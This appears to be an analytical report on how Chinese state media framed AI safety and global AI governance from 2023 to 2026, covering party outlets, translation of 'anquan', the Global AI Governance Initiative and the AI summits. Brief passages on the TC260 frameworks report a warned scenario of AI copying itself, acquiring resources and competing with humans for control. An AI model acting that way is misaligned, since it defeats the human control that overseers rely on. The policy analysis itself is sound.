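# How Chinese state media framed AI safety and global AI governance, 2023 to 2025

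## The outlets, their authority and the double meaning of "anquan"

Chinese state media are the news outlets that the Chinese Communist Party or the Chinese state owns and directs. In the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the central outlets settled on a stable account of artificial intelligence (AI). They said that China must develop the technology while keeping it secure, and that governments should write its rules through the United Nations, with a larger voice for developing countries. This account appears in front-page reports of speeches by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and China's president, and in newspaper columns under pen names, television bulletins and essays by professors. These texts differ widely in authority. The account's central word, *anquan* (安全), is also hard to translate because it covers both "safety" and "security".

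### Four outlets and their owners

People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, the body of about two hundred full members that formally leads the party between its five-yearly congresses. State Media Monitor, in its profile *People's Daily* (2025), describes the paper as stating the party's position rather than reporting on it. Chinese officials and foreign governments read its commentaries that way.

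Xinhua, the state news agency under the State Council (China's cabinet), is the single release channel for authoritative party and government news, according to State Media Monitor's *China*, so other outlets generally print its text when the leaders meet. Xinhua earns much of its own money, with direct state funding making up only 32.3 per cent of its income in 2025, but this has not loosened control. Its budget papers describe its staff as party people first and Xinhua people second.

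Guangming Daily is aimed at academics, teachers, scientists and people in cultural work. It belongs to the Central Committee, and the party's Central Publicity Department manages it. Its most famous article, published in May 1978, argued that practice is the only test of truth and helped start the debate that preceded China's reform era. State Media Monitor, in *Guangming Daily* (2025), warns against treating the article as a sign of independence, because the senior party leader Hu Yaobang had reviewed the text beforehand. The paper prints many pieces by officials, academics and analysts. It is widely distributed to government bodies, enterprises and state universities, according to *Original Source*, a note by the Washington think tank CSIS.

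CCTV, the national television broadcaster, reaches a mass audience. In 2018 the party merged it with the domestic and international state radio services into China Media Group, under the Publicity Department. CGTN is its foreign-language arm.

China Daily, Global Times and the regional party papers carry less official authority than these four. China Daily is an English-language paper whose stated purpose is to present China to foreigners. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid in the People's Daily group with more latitude than its parent, and provincial and city party committees run their own papers. Official ownership does not make everything these papers publish government policy. In July 2026, China Daily posted an AI-generated video that showed Filipinos as monkeys. State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026) reports that after Manila demanded the video's removal, a Chinese Foreign Ministry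 spokesperson said it was not an act of the government.

*Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (DigiChina, 2018) notes that official media often give considerably less detail in English than in Chinese. *Xi–Biden Summit coverage* (Zhang and Shaw, 2024) compares how People's Daily and the English-language China Daily handled Xi's meeting with the US president, Joe Biden, in November 2023. Both presented the summit favourably, but People's Daily kept to agreement and cooperation, while China Daily also covered contentious issues, in a style closer to Western news. Someone who reads only the English texts may therefore miss party language but see disputes that the domestic paper leaves out.

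### Which texts carry the party's authority

Within each outlet, authority depends on the kind of text. Leaders' speeches and readouts, the official summaries of meetings, rank highest. Xinhua issues the readouts and the other outlets repeat them, often word for word. When the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI in October 2018, the computer scientist Gao Wen gave the lecture. In DigiChina's translation of the readout, one sentence mentions that Gao explained the subject and offered suggestions, and nearly all the rest sets out what Xi wanted done. The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

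Commentary under a standing pen name comes next. People's Daily employs writing groups, and informed readers can tell from their pseudonyms how much authority a text carries. One pseudonym, used for international affairs, is He Yin (和音, roughly "harmonious sound"). The column began in 2019 with the editorial board's approval, to promote and interpret Xi's political thought, according to *Proactively Engaging in and Leading the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post that includes a full translation of one column. The newsletter's praise for the column's influence reads rather like People's Daily's own publicity, but the translated text fits the mandate it describes. That text, from April 2024, offered little new policy. It restated the principles Xi had announced the previous October, gave reasons for them, and listed the meetings where Chinese representatives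 had promoted them. He Yin columns are good evidence of how the party wants readers to understand a settled position, but they don't reliably indicate that a position is about to change.

Signed articles by experts carry less weight and can include ideas that the leadership has not adopted. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy, called in one clause for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) compares the texts that followed. An official explainer named risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later op-ed in People's Daily went further and called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. The explainer, which ranks higher, does not show that the party had adopted the concerns of Western AI safety researchers, though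 someone who read only the op-ed could conclude that it had.

A scientist's view in a party paper is not the party's position. Publication shows that editors found the view acceptable, perhaps useful, but it does not commit the Central Committee. The scientists also disagree with each other, so the leadership cannot hold all their views. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks) as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argued for an urgent shift of research toward safety. Scientists' opinions still matter because, as Sheehan points out, senior academics in China sit on government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. An expert essay can be an early sign of a debate inside the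 system, but it does not show how that debate will end.

Interviews and reprints carry the least authority. A quotation in a news report usually supports the report's point, and quotations from foreigners need particular care. People's Daily once ran a commentary on friendship with China under the name of the basketball player LeBron James, but his representatives said he had only given interviews. Lingua Sinica's *Xi Jinping*, on a page of the China Media Project's writing about the paper, describes a similar case from 2016, in which an American journalism professor learned that a telephone conversation had become a bylined attack on Western free speech. The outlets' websites also repost articles from elsewhere, often with a notice that the views are the author's own.

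### One word for safety and security

A frame is the choice of which problem, cause, responsible party and remedy a report makes prominent. The usual definition in communication research goes back to Robert Entman's article *Framing* (1993). Two reports can agree on every fact and still frame an event differently. A translator who chooses a word for *anquan* makes part of the framing choice for the reader.

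*Anquan* covers both the prevention of accidents and protection from threats, including political ones. Applied to AI, it can mean preventing a catastrophic failure of an advanced system, protecting a model from cyberattacks, or blocking politically sensitive content. The party formula "balance development and security" uses the same word. The context sometimes makes the meaning clear. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. The Third Plenum's clause appears in a passage on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Sheehan therefore thinks it concerns large-scale threats to the public, but acknowledges that the party has not said which ones.

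### The meeting of 30 May 2023

On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission since the party congress the previous autumn. The same day, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), in which leading scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Foreign reports soon mentioned the two events together.

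Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议强调* (2023), mentions AI once. The clause is second in a list of five tasks:

1. protect political security;
2. raise the level of *anquan* governance for networks, data and AI;
3. speed up a system for monitoring national security risks and giving early warning;
4. build up national security law;
5. strengthen national security education.

The two documents named in the readout are about the early-warning system and education. Most of the remaining text is about a harsher security environment, the need to prepare for extreme scenarios and modernising the security apparatus, and the headline does not mention AI.

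The English dispatch, which CGTN carried as *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), keeps the first three tasks but omits the last two and the Chinese text's praise for the commission's "spirit of struggle", so AI takes up a larger share of the English text than of the Chinese. In the next day's issue of his newsletter, *National Security Commission meets*, Bishop (2023) wrote that the Chinese readout was longer and more interesting, and that it was mainly about coordinating security and development.

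News outlets emphasized different parts of this material. Caixin's *Xi Calls China’s National Security Situation Complex and Grave* (2023), a brief from a Chinese business publisher that drew on CCTV, left AI out of its headline. Global Times (2023) repeated the AI clause in passing, after an expert's remarks on Saudi-Iranian reconciliation and American sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023) made AI the subject of the whole story and noted that the party's statement "followed" the warning by scientists and industry leaders. The article quotes Xinhua accurately, but the emphasis is the newspaper's own. Xinhua framed the problem as a more dangerous environment for the party and the state, with AI as one field that the security apparatus has to govern, while the Los Angeles Times framed AI itself as the problem.

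The timing doesn't suggest a reply either. The commission met in the afternoon in Beijing, between midnight and six in the morning in New York, before the American working day had begun. Officials must have drafted the documents it adopted well in advance.

The same article quoted Beijing Youth Daily, an official newspaper in the capital, as reporting that the meeting had reinforced the need to "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". Xinhua's readout has no such sentence, but the 2018 Politburo readout has a very similar one, which DigiChina translated as ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Most likely the Beijing paper had reused Xi's old line as background. Anquan was thus translated as "secure" in 2018 and "safety" in 2023. Next to a warning of human extinction, "safety" suggests a worry about AI escaping human control. Sheehan examined how leaders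 had used the phrase over the years and found that the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

### What content analyses have measured

One well-documented day cannot show how common a frame is. Content analysis is meant to measure this by sorting large numbers of articles into categories.

The most direct study of the central press is Zhu and Zhong's *Changes in Government Attention to AI Topics* (2024). They collected about 16,343 AI-related articles published by People's Daily Online between March 2021 and February 2024, split them into two periods at the release of ChatGPT, and combined counting with qualitative reading. They found that coverage in the first 21 months focused on applications and development in a promotional tone. Over the next 15 months it became more varied and gradually moved toward reflection on potential risks. The timing suggests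 that ChatGPT triggered the shift, but Chinese regulators were writing rules for generative AI in the same months, and a comparison of two periods cannot separate the two influences.

Zhu and Zhong's sample has a more basic weakness. People's Daily Online, the portal of a listed subsidiary, carries far more than the printed paper, and a plain article count gives a Politburo readout and a reposted interview the same weight. Zhu and Zhong also treat the articles as a measure of government attention, but counts in party media closely follow the political calendar. Lingua Sinica found that Xi's headline appearances in People's Daily fell by 21 per cent in 2025, to just under 600, and suggested fewer foreign trips as one explanation, because the paper may run a separate front-page story for each leader he meets. A summit or a speech could likewise increase the number of articles on AI risk even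 if no one had become more worried about it.

In *The representation of artificial intelligence in China’s regional media*, Smirnova, Ilchenko and Ju (2026) did a smaller study of 343 items from 2024 in two regional newspapers. They used separate statistics to identify each newspaper's most characteristic words and the pairs of words that occurred together more often than chance would predict, then read 49 items closely. Dazhong Daily, in Shandong, presented AI mainly as a tool for modernising industry and carrying out government policy. Yangcheng Evening News, in Guangdong, wrote more about international technology trends and markets. So local economic interests affect how these newspapers present the national account of AI, at least in these two provinces.

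International comparisons are less useful for understanding Chinese state media. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 news sites in 27 countries. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to select the articles that reported effects of AI and summarise the harms. On 300 articles that one author labelled by hand, the model's selection scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no errors. Of the six categories of harm, societal risks ranked first and existential risks fifth. An English-only collection cannot capture what Chinese party papers print for Chinese readers. The study is also based on the premise that coverage shows what journalists independent of AI developers consider important, which does not apply to an outlet that takes its priorities from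 the party.

*The AI revolution and techno-nationalism* (2024) examines how state media portrayed ChatGPT and how the Chinese public responded. Its main finding is that public attitudes ranged from admiration of the West to anti-Western nationalism. None of these studies focuses on Guangming Daily, and CCTV's bulletins have received little more attention. The neglect of Guangming Daily is the more serious gap. Academics write in it for other academics, so arguments about AI risk are likely to appear there before the leadership takes a position on them.

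## The "development and security" formula and the Global AI Governance Initiative

The party paired development with security long before it had a policy on chatbots. In April 2014, Xi told the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. In 2020, the Central Committee made "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) a guiding principle of its next five-year plan. Texts about AI more often use the phrase "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). The 2016 Cybersecurity Law had already called for equal emphasis on network security and the spread of information technology.

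The Politburo applied the pairing to the new generation of AI in late April 2023. In *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation*, Nurmamat quotes its advice to value the development of artificial general intelligence, create an environment for innovation and "pay attention to risk prevention". People's Daily followed in mid-2023 with an op-ed which, as Ben Jiang reported in *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives*, predicted that generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, would become an essential part of work and daily life, stimulate growth and drive a new industrial revolution. The op-ed also warned of risks and called for regulation. It treated regulation as something that accompanies deployment, and that has remained the formula's main practical meaning.

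### What the formula allows and what it leaves open

The formula entered binding rules that July, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). Article 3 commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. The CAC had published a stricter draft in April. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun compared the two versions and found that the final one covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover research or companies' internal use, which greatly lightened the burden on developers still building a model.

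People's Daily explained the rules in a similar way. Jin (2023), in *China issues new rules on generative AI*, described the measures to encourage innovation, including support for Chinese algorithms and chips, before the prohibitions, which bar providers and users from endangering national security, harming the national image or inciting secession. Xin Yongfei, a policy researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told the paper that AI's "black box" could lead to "uncontrollable behaviors that make supervision difficult". Xin's remedies were security assessments, algorithm registration and disclosure, so "uncontrollable" here mainly meant hard for regulators to supervise. On Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, Li Aijun took Article 3 as a sign that the state would support and promote the industry, and compared another article to a safe harbour. That article requires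 a provider that finds illegal content to stop and remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. China Daily (2023) reported that officials and experts used the formula in August, including Sui Jing of the industry ministry, who called innovation the fundamental driving force.

So a company may launch quickly if it filters its output and submits to supervision. Between the April draft and the July rules, development took priority over security on research and internal use. But the final rules still require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, as Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. "Equal emphasis" would have been consistent with the opposite result in either case, because the formula doesn't specify which goal takes priority when they conflict.

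Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat a party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", according to Sheehan. On this view, delaying development is itself a security risk, so the two goals cannot conflict. The leadership has not always spoken as if the matter were settled, though. In July 2025, two years after the Measures declared the two goals equal, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai by saying that finding the balance "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", as the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

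### The Initiative, theme by theme

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, to an audience drawn largely from developing countries. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated under five agenda items, which ranged from sustainable development to biological weapons (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The English text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, *Global AI Governance Initiative*) has three opening paragraphs followed by eleven paragraphs of unranked proposals. The phrase "equal emphasis on development and security" appears in the second opening paragraph.

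The first proposal is for "people-centered" development. Its goal is human wellbeing, provided that AI also preserves "social security" (public safety, not welfare payments) and respects the rights and interests of humanity as a whole.

The Initiative next states that countries supplying AI products should respect the sovereignty of the countries that receive them and obey their laws, and that no one should use AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another state's social system. The Chinese text, which Wang quotes, adds that suppliers should accept the receiving country's legal jurisdiction, a clause missing from the English version.

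The proposal on equal rights would give every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, the same right to develop and use AI. China also asks developers to share the technology as open source. It opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, but the Initiative does not name anyone responsible for them. The United States had tightened limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before Xi spoke.

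One paragraph of the Initiative calls for risk-based testing with tiered management, which resembles the graded supervision that Jin had described in China three months earlier. It also calls on research and development bodies to make AI more explainable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Initiative does not define control or specify what should happen if a developer loses it. Sheehan traces the phrase to ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. Those norms were soft law from a single ministry, and in his view the Initiative made the phrase a principle endorsed by the top leadership.

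Another paragraph encourages using AI to prevent AI risks. Ben Jiang's *China should seize new AI opportunities set to reshape global power dynamics* describes a similar proposal by a research unit of People's Daily, but that proposal concerned political, ideological and cultural risks. On military AI, China asks major countries only for a "prudent and responsible attitude".

The last paragraph calls for giving developing countries a larger voice and helping them close their capacity gap. It ends by supporting discussions within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. China left the institution's powers, membership and timetable open.

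### How He Yin turned the text into a frame

People's Daily published an English column on the Initiative by He Yin on 2 November 2023. *China voices to lead global AI governance* (2023) copies its description of the problem almost word for word from the official text, saying that AI poses "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The column lists the areas affected, from law and ethics to the economy and the military, but gives no example of a harm. It quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to add urgency. It then describes China as "a responsible AI power" that has "always" taken governance seriously and is "gradually" building up its own laws.

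The Initiative criticises exclusive groups in general, but He Yin blames "some Western countries" that create a "small yard and high fence" and foster an AI divide. Biden administration officials used the phrase themselves to describe strict controls on a small set of sensitive technologies, including advanced chips. He Yin contrasts these countries' conduct with China's "broad-mindedness and unselfishness".

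The column begins with the unpredictability of AI systems but never explains what causes it or who is responsible. It instead blames Western policy for the AI divide, and its remedies (equal rights, aid to developing countries, rules by consensus) fit that divide much better than they fit a dangerous system. It gives the Initiative's technical proposals correspondingly little space, omitting risk-level testing and mentioning human control only as "controllability", in a list with privacy and fairness. It also omits sovereignty, military AI and the UN institution.

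A longer People's Daily article four weeks later, Liu's *China contributes to improving global AI governance* (2023), restored some of this. In it, the legal scholar Zhang Xin attributed the risks to capital's pursuit of profit, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences stressed robust and safe technology. But the article closes with Zhang Li, a researcher at a state think tank, who says that China is speaking up for developing countries and acting as "a responsible major country in improving global governance". He Yin's column had already used nearly the same words. Zhang Li may have been repeating the column, or an editor may have supplied the language, but either way the quotation is hardly independent support for it. A People's Daily (2023) commentary at the end of December repeated the phrases "responsible AI power" and "equal emphasis", and welcomed the government dialogue on AI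 that Xi and Biden had agreed on in November.

The later column, on "participating in and leading" AI governance, appeared on 3 April 2024. He Yin mentions "nearly half a year" of work since October 2023 and China's attendance at the British AI summit that November, so the year must be 2024. Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation could cast doubt on the year because it misdates an American-sponsored UN resolution of March 2024 to March 2023.

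By then He Yin was presenting China less as the author of a proposal than as an "indispensable" participant able to lead. The November column had mentioned the UN only through Guterres, but He Yin now called it the "main channel" for governance and again referred to the proposed UN institution. The phrase "some Western countries" no longer appeared. The Chinese text still condemns the "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), but the translation omits the phrase and so reads more mildly.

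The April column also explains the formula more fully than the November one. He Yin wrote that governance is fundamentally meant to prevent risks and make full use of AI's opportunities, not to restrict development. This comes close to putting development ahead of security, since rules that slowed AI down would need a special justification. That July, He Yin's *2024 World AI Conference* (2024) presented the Shanghai conference as a step in carrying out the Initiative.

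### How "security" acquired content

These commentaries describe risks only in the abstract. More specific risks came mostly from technical bodies, although the party leadership opened the way with the Third Plenum decision of July 2024. Its official English version asks the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official wording makes safe AI the goal, whereas "AI safety" in Sheehan's version only names the area to be regulated. A separate clause in the decision covers improving how the country develops and manages generative AI, which is good evidence that *anquan* in the oversight clause meant more than censorship. The People's Daily op-ed on "frontier safety technology" follows this broader reading.

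In September 2024 a standards committee under the CAC, known as TC260, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the China Media Project, a research group, the framework lists many risks, some inherent in the technology and others arising from its use. They include hallucination, discrimination, crime, leaks of state secrets and threats to "ideological security". The list also includes other states' "malicious" blocking of the AI supply chain, so a chip embargo and a faulty model are both *anquan* problems. It ends with a warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. The framework is not binding, and the China Media Project calls it a roadmap, or even a wishlist.

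The readout of the Politburo's April 2025 study session was the first Chinese government text to refer to "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, which is more concrete than the Third Plenum's one clause. He also spoke at length about chips, basic software, data, tax incentives and government procurement. The readout mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence. The session's lecturer, Zheng Nanning, is a computer vision expert who has seldom discussed large models in public.

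Ten days before the session, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that repeated the slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". The same newsletter interprets this as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. The evidence is weak, because the slogan has an older sense of national control, and Chen also complains in the essay that advanced countries are blocking latecomers.

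TC260 went further in Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks and identify several real additions:

- a fuller warning that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with a proposal to remove such material from training data;
- the first authoritative Chinese discussion of dangers from open models, which anyone can download and alter;
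- a principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, backed by "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

China Daily explained the document to foreign readers two months later. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) led with loss of control and quoted commentaries by two experts. One of them, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the framework guarded "the long-term survival of humanity". The article makes the change look larger than it was. It lists the warning about self-replicating, power-seeking AI under a newly introduced category of risks, but the 2024 version contained nearly the same sentence. The new wording adds that intelligence might "leap" suddenly and beyond expectation.

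### Xi's remarks of July 2026

Xi himself addressed the subject publicly when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Near the end of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he called on his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, described this as his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In the speech, he also repeated the monitoring, warning and emergency systems of April 2025 and said that AI must always remain under human control. Immediately afterwards, he opposed countries that apply the idea of national security too broadly in AI.

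State media gave the new phrase little prominence. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) and the Foreign Ministry's much longer readout, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), both kept "human control" but left out "loss of control". The overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed the text of the speech. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) opened with "immense opportunities and governance challenges", and a Xinhua (2026) feature repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

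The formula changed in translation. In the Chinese version of the official bilingual text, Xi says that China upholds equal emphasis on development and security. In the English version, he says that China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The English no longer presents development as an equal goal, so foreign readers receive a firmer promise of safety than Chinese readers do.

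### Growing concern, or a state-centred idea of governance?

Sheehan argued in 2024 that evidence was mounting that China shared the worry about extreme risks. Later texts partly support him. The idea of human control appeared in a ministry committee's norms in 2021 and in Xi's Initiative in 2023, and the idea of AI escaping control appeared in TC260's framework in 2024 and in Xi's speech in 2026. In both cases experts wrote the idea down about two years before Xi used it in public. One would expect this whether experts were persuading the leadership or officials had simply found the language useful abroad. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, suggested that China needs to engage with international safety concerns to be a credible leader, and left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati doubted that "loss of control" yet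 means what AI safety researchers mean by it.

Policy is a stricter test of China's priorities than vocabulary. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the UN General Assembly the following week. Ten days after the release, TC260 began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading risks. Both steps suggest that the framework was meant to be used. Yet concern over political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer conclude that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They make a sound case that concern about severe risks is growing in China, but their evidence does not show that those risks now outrank growth or censorship.

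Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that China's proposals put sovereignty and state control first, give little attention to non-state actors and offer few commitments to individual rights. Much of this is true of the Initiative, which does not mention freedom of expression or access to information and treats the manipulation of public opinion as an offence against states. But she overstates other points. The Initiative does cover privacy, bias and discrimination, and it invites companies, civil organisations and individuals to take part in governance, though it gives them no defined role.

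Wang also cites China's refusal to join agreements made outside its preferred forums, but her examples are uneven. China is not a member of the Council of Europe, which produced the AI convention she cites, and the United States, like China, stayed out of a 2026 declaration on military AI. China did sign the declaration at the British summit in 2023. The domestic rules are better evidence for her argument, since the Interim Measures restrict what a chatbot may produce on grounds of "national image."

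The two accounts are compatible. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the party's fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". An official can sincerely fear losing control of an AI system and still want the state, rather than courts or citizens, to decide when to stop it.

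## Reporting on the AI summits and the 2024 UN resolution

Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, Chinese officials presented it at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit had a different agenda, and Britain had invited ministers, companies and researchers to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation.

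### Bletchley: the declaration and Xinhua's dispatch

China, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) on the first day of the summit. Its best-known passage concerns "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The passage warns of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Other passages cover human rights, sustainable development and capacity-building, which means helping developing countries gain the skills, infrastructure and data to use and govern AI. The declaration leaves further work to "existing international fora" without singling out the UN.

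The English dispatch from Bletchley that day, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, mentions neither the declaration nor catastrophic harm. Xinhua reported that Wu had spoken and that the delegation had promoted the Initiative. China wanted better representation for developing countries, a narrower "intelligence gap" and equal importance for development and security. Much of this repeated earlier language. In the Initiative's opening lines, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already combined the equal importance of development and security with a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", and Xinhua attributed nearly the same sentence to the delegation.

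Timing does not explain the omission, because Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced the declaration at the opening session, where Wu also spoke. CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023), last updated on the afternoon of 2 November, does not mention it either. CGTN also left out the development-and-security formula, but added that China was taking part "as a developing country". In China Daily, Xing (2023) relied on CCTV for an advance account of Wu's message. The headline, *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England*, gave China the leading role at a British event.

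Xinhua's English service also left out Wu's own call for AI to remain under human control, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, used that call for its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The demand was official policy, since the Initiative contains it. Xinhua's nearest equivalent was a call to strengthen "technology risk management and control", which could apply to almost any technology.

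It is unclear whether Xinhua's Chinese report also omitted the declaration. The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, quoted a long passage from the report that closely follows the English dispatch. The passage includes a call for more "voice" (发言权) as well as more representation for developing countries, and like the English it mentions risk control but not human control. It doesn't mention the declaration, but The Paper had described the declaration elsewhere in the same article and had no need to quote Xinhua on it.

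### How other outlets handled the warning

Chinese readers could still learn about the warning. The summary at the top of Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, a repost of The Paper's article, mentions fears that powerful future models could threaten human survival. This is stronger than the declaration, which does not mention survival or extinction. The article also covers differences between British and American priorities and a quarrel among leading scientists over regulation. The reprint has little official authority, but it shows that editors did not consider the subject off limits.

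Global Times also strengthened the language in English. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) opens by describing a declaration that AI poses "catastrophic risk to humanity". None of the Chinese experts in the article discusses that risk. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar in Nanjing, said that China could represent the Global South, and praised China for allowing commercial use first and regulating when necessary. Qin An, a security specialist, accused Western countries of forming a "small circle" against China, after Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions might not be suitable for Chinese delegates. By the end, the article presents Western exclusion as the problem, rather than dangerous models. He Yin's first column on the Initiative, published in People's Daily the same day, made a similar shift.

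The paper's Chinese reporters returned to the summit about a week later. In the headline *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, Cui and Chen (2023) asked whether the declaration could prevent an AI "rebellion". The declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" appears in their article as *wuyishi kongzhi* (无意识控制), literally "unconscious control". Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explained this as hallucination, in which a model trained on flawed data produces something false and people believe it. Yao also recommended aligning models with human values, but hallucination is a much smaller worry than a powerful system that its developers cannot direct.

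Cui and Chen's example of the "rebellion" was an accident in South Korea, where an industrial robot killed a worker after failing to distinguish him from a box of farm produce. A robotics executive recommended firewalls and said robots must never be able to harm people. The headline was alarming, but the article described familiar engineering problems. It ends with Zeng Yi, who had attended the summit. He hoped 40 or more countries would be invited the next year, and said only the UN was really suitable for inclusive global governance.

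China Daily left out the passage on catastrophic harm and presented the declaration as close to China's position. Its editorial *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) compares the "spirit" of the Initiative with a sentence in the declaration about using AI "for good and for all". The comparison has some basis, because the declaration supports help for developing countries. But the editorial also praises the Initiative for protecting the sovereignty of countries that receive AI products, which the declaration does not mention.

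### Seoul and Paris

The Chinese government played a smaller part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It attended the ministers' session but did not join 27 countries and the European Union in endorsing the closing statement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the summit's voluntary commitments for developers. The signatories promised safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Two more Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in Paris the following February.

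In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments, drawn up by an industry alliance that works closely with a government think tank. The companies promised dedicated safety teams, testing and research on frontier safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the Seoul text put more emphasis on defining critical thresholds. This difference is significant because a threshold determines when a company has to act.

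In January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned that uncontrolled international competition was a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that officials had not previously applied the term to international AI competition. Ding repeated the party's usual complaint about unequal access, saying that AI should not become a "game for the rich".

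Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, to Paris as his special representative. Zhang promoted the Initiative and called for development that safeguards security. China signed the final statement with about 60 other participants, including the European Union, India and Japan, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

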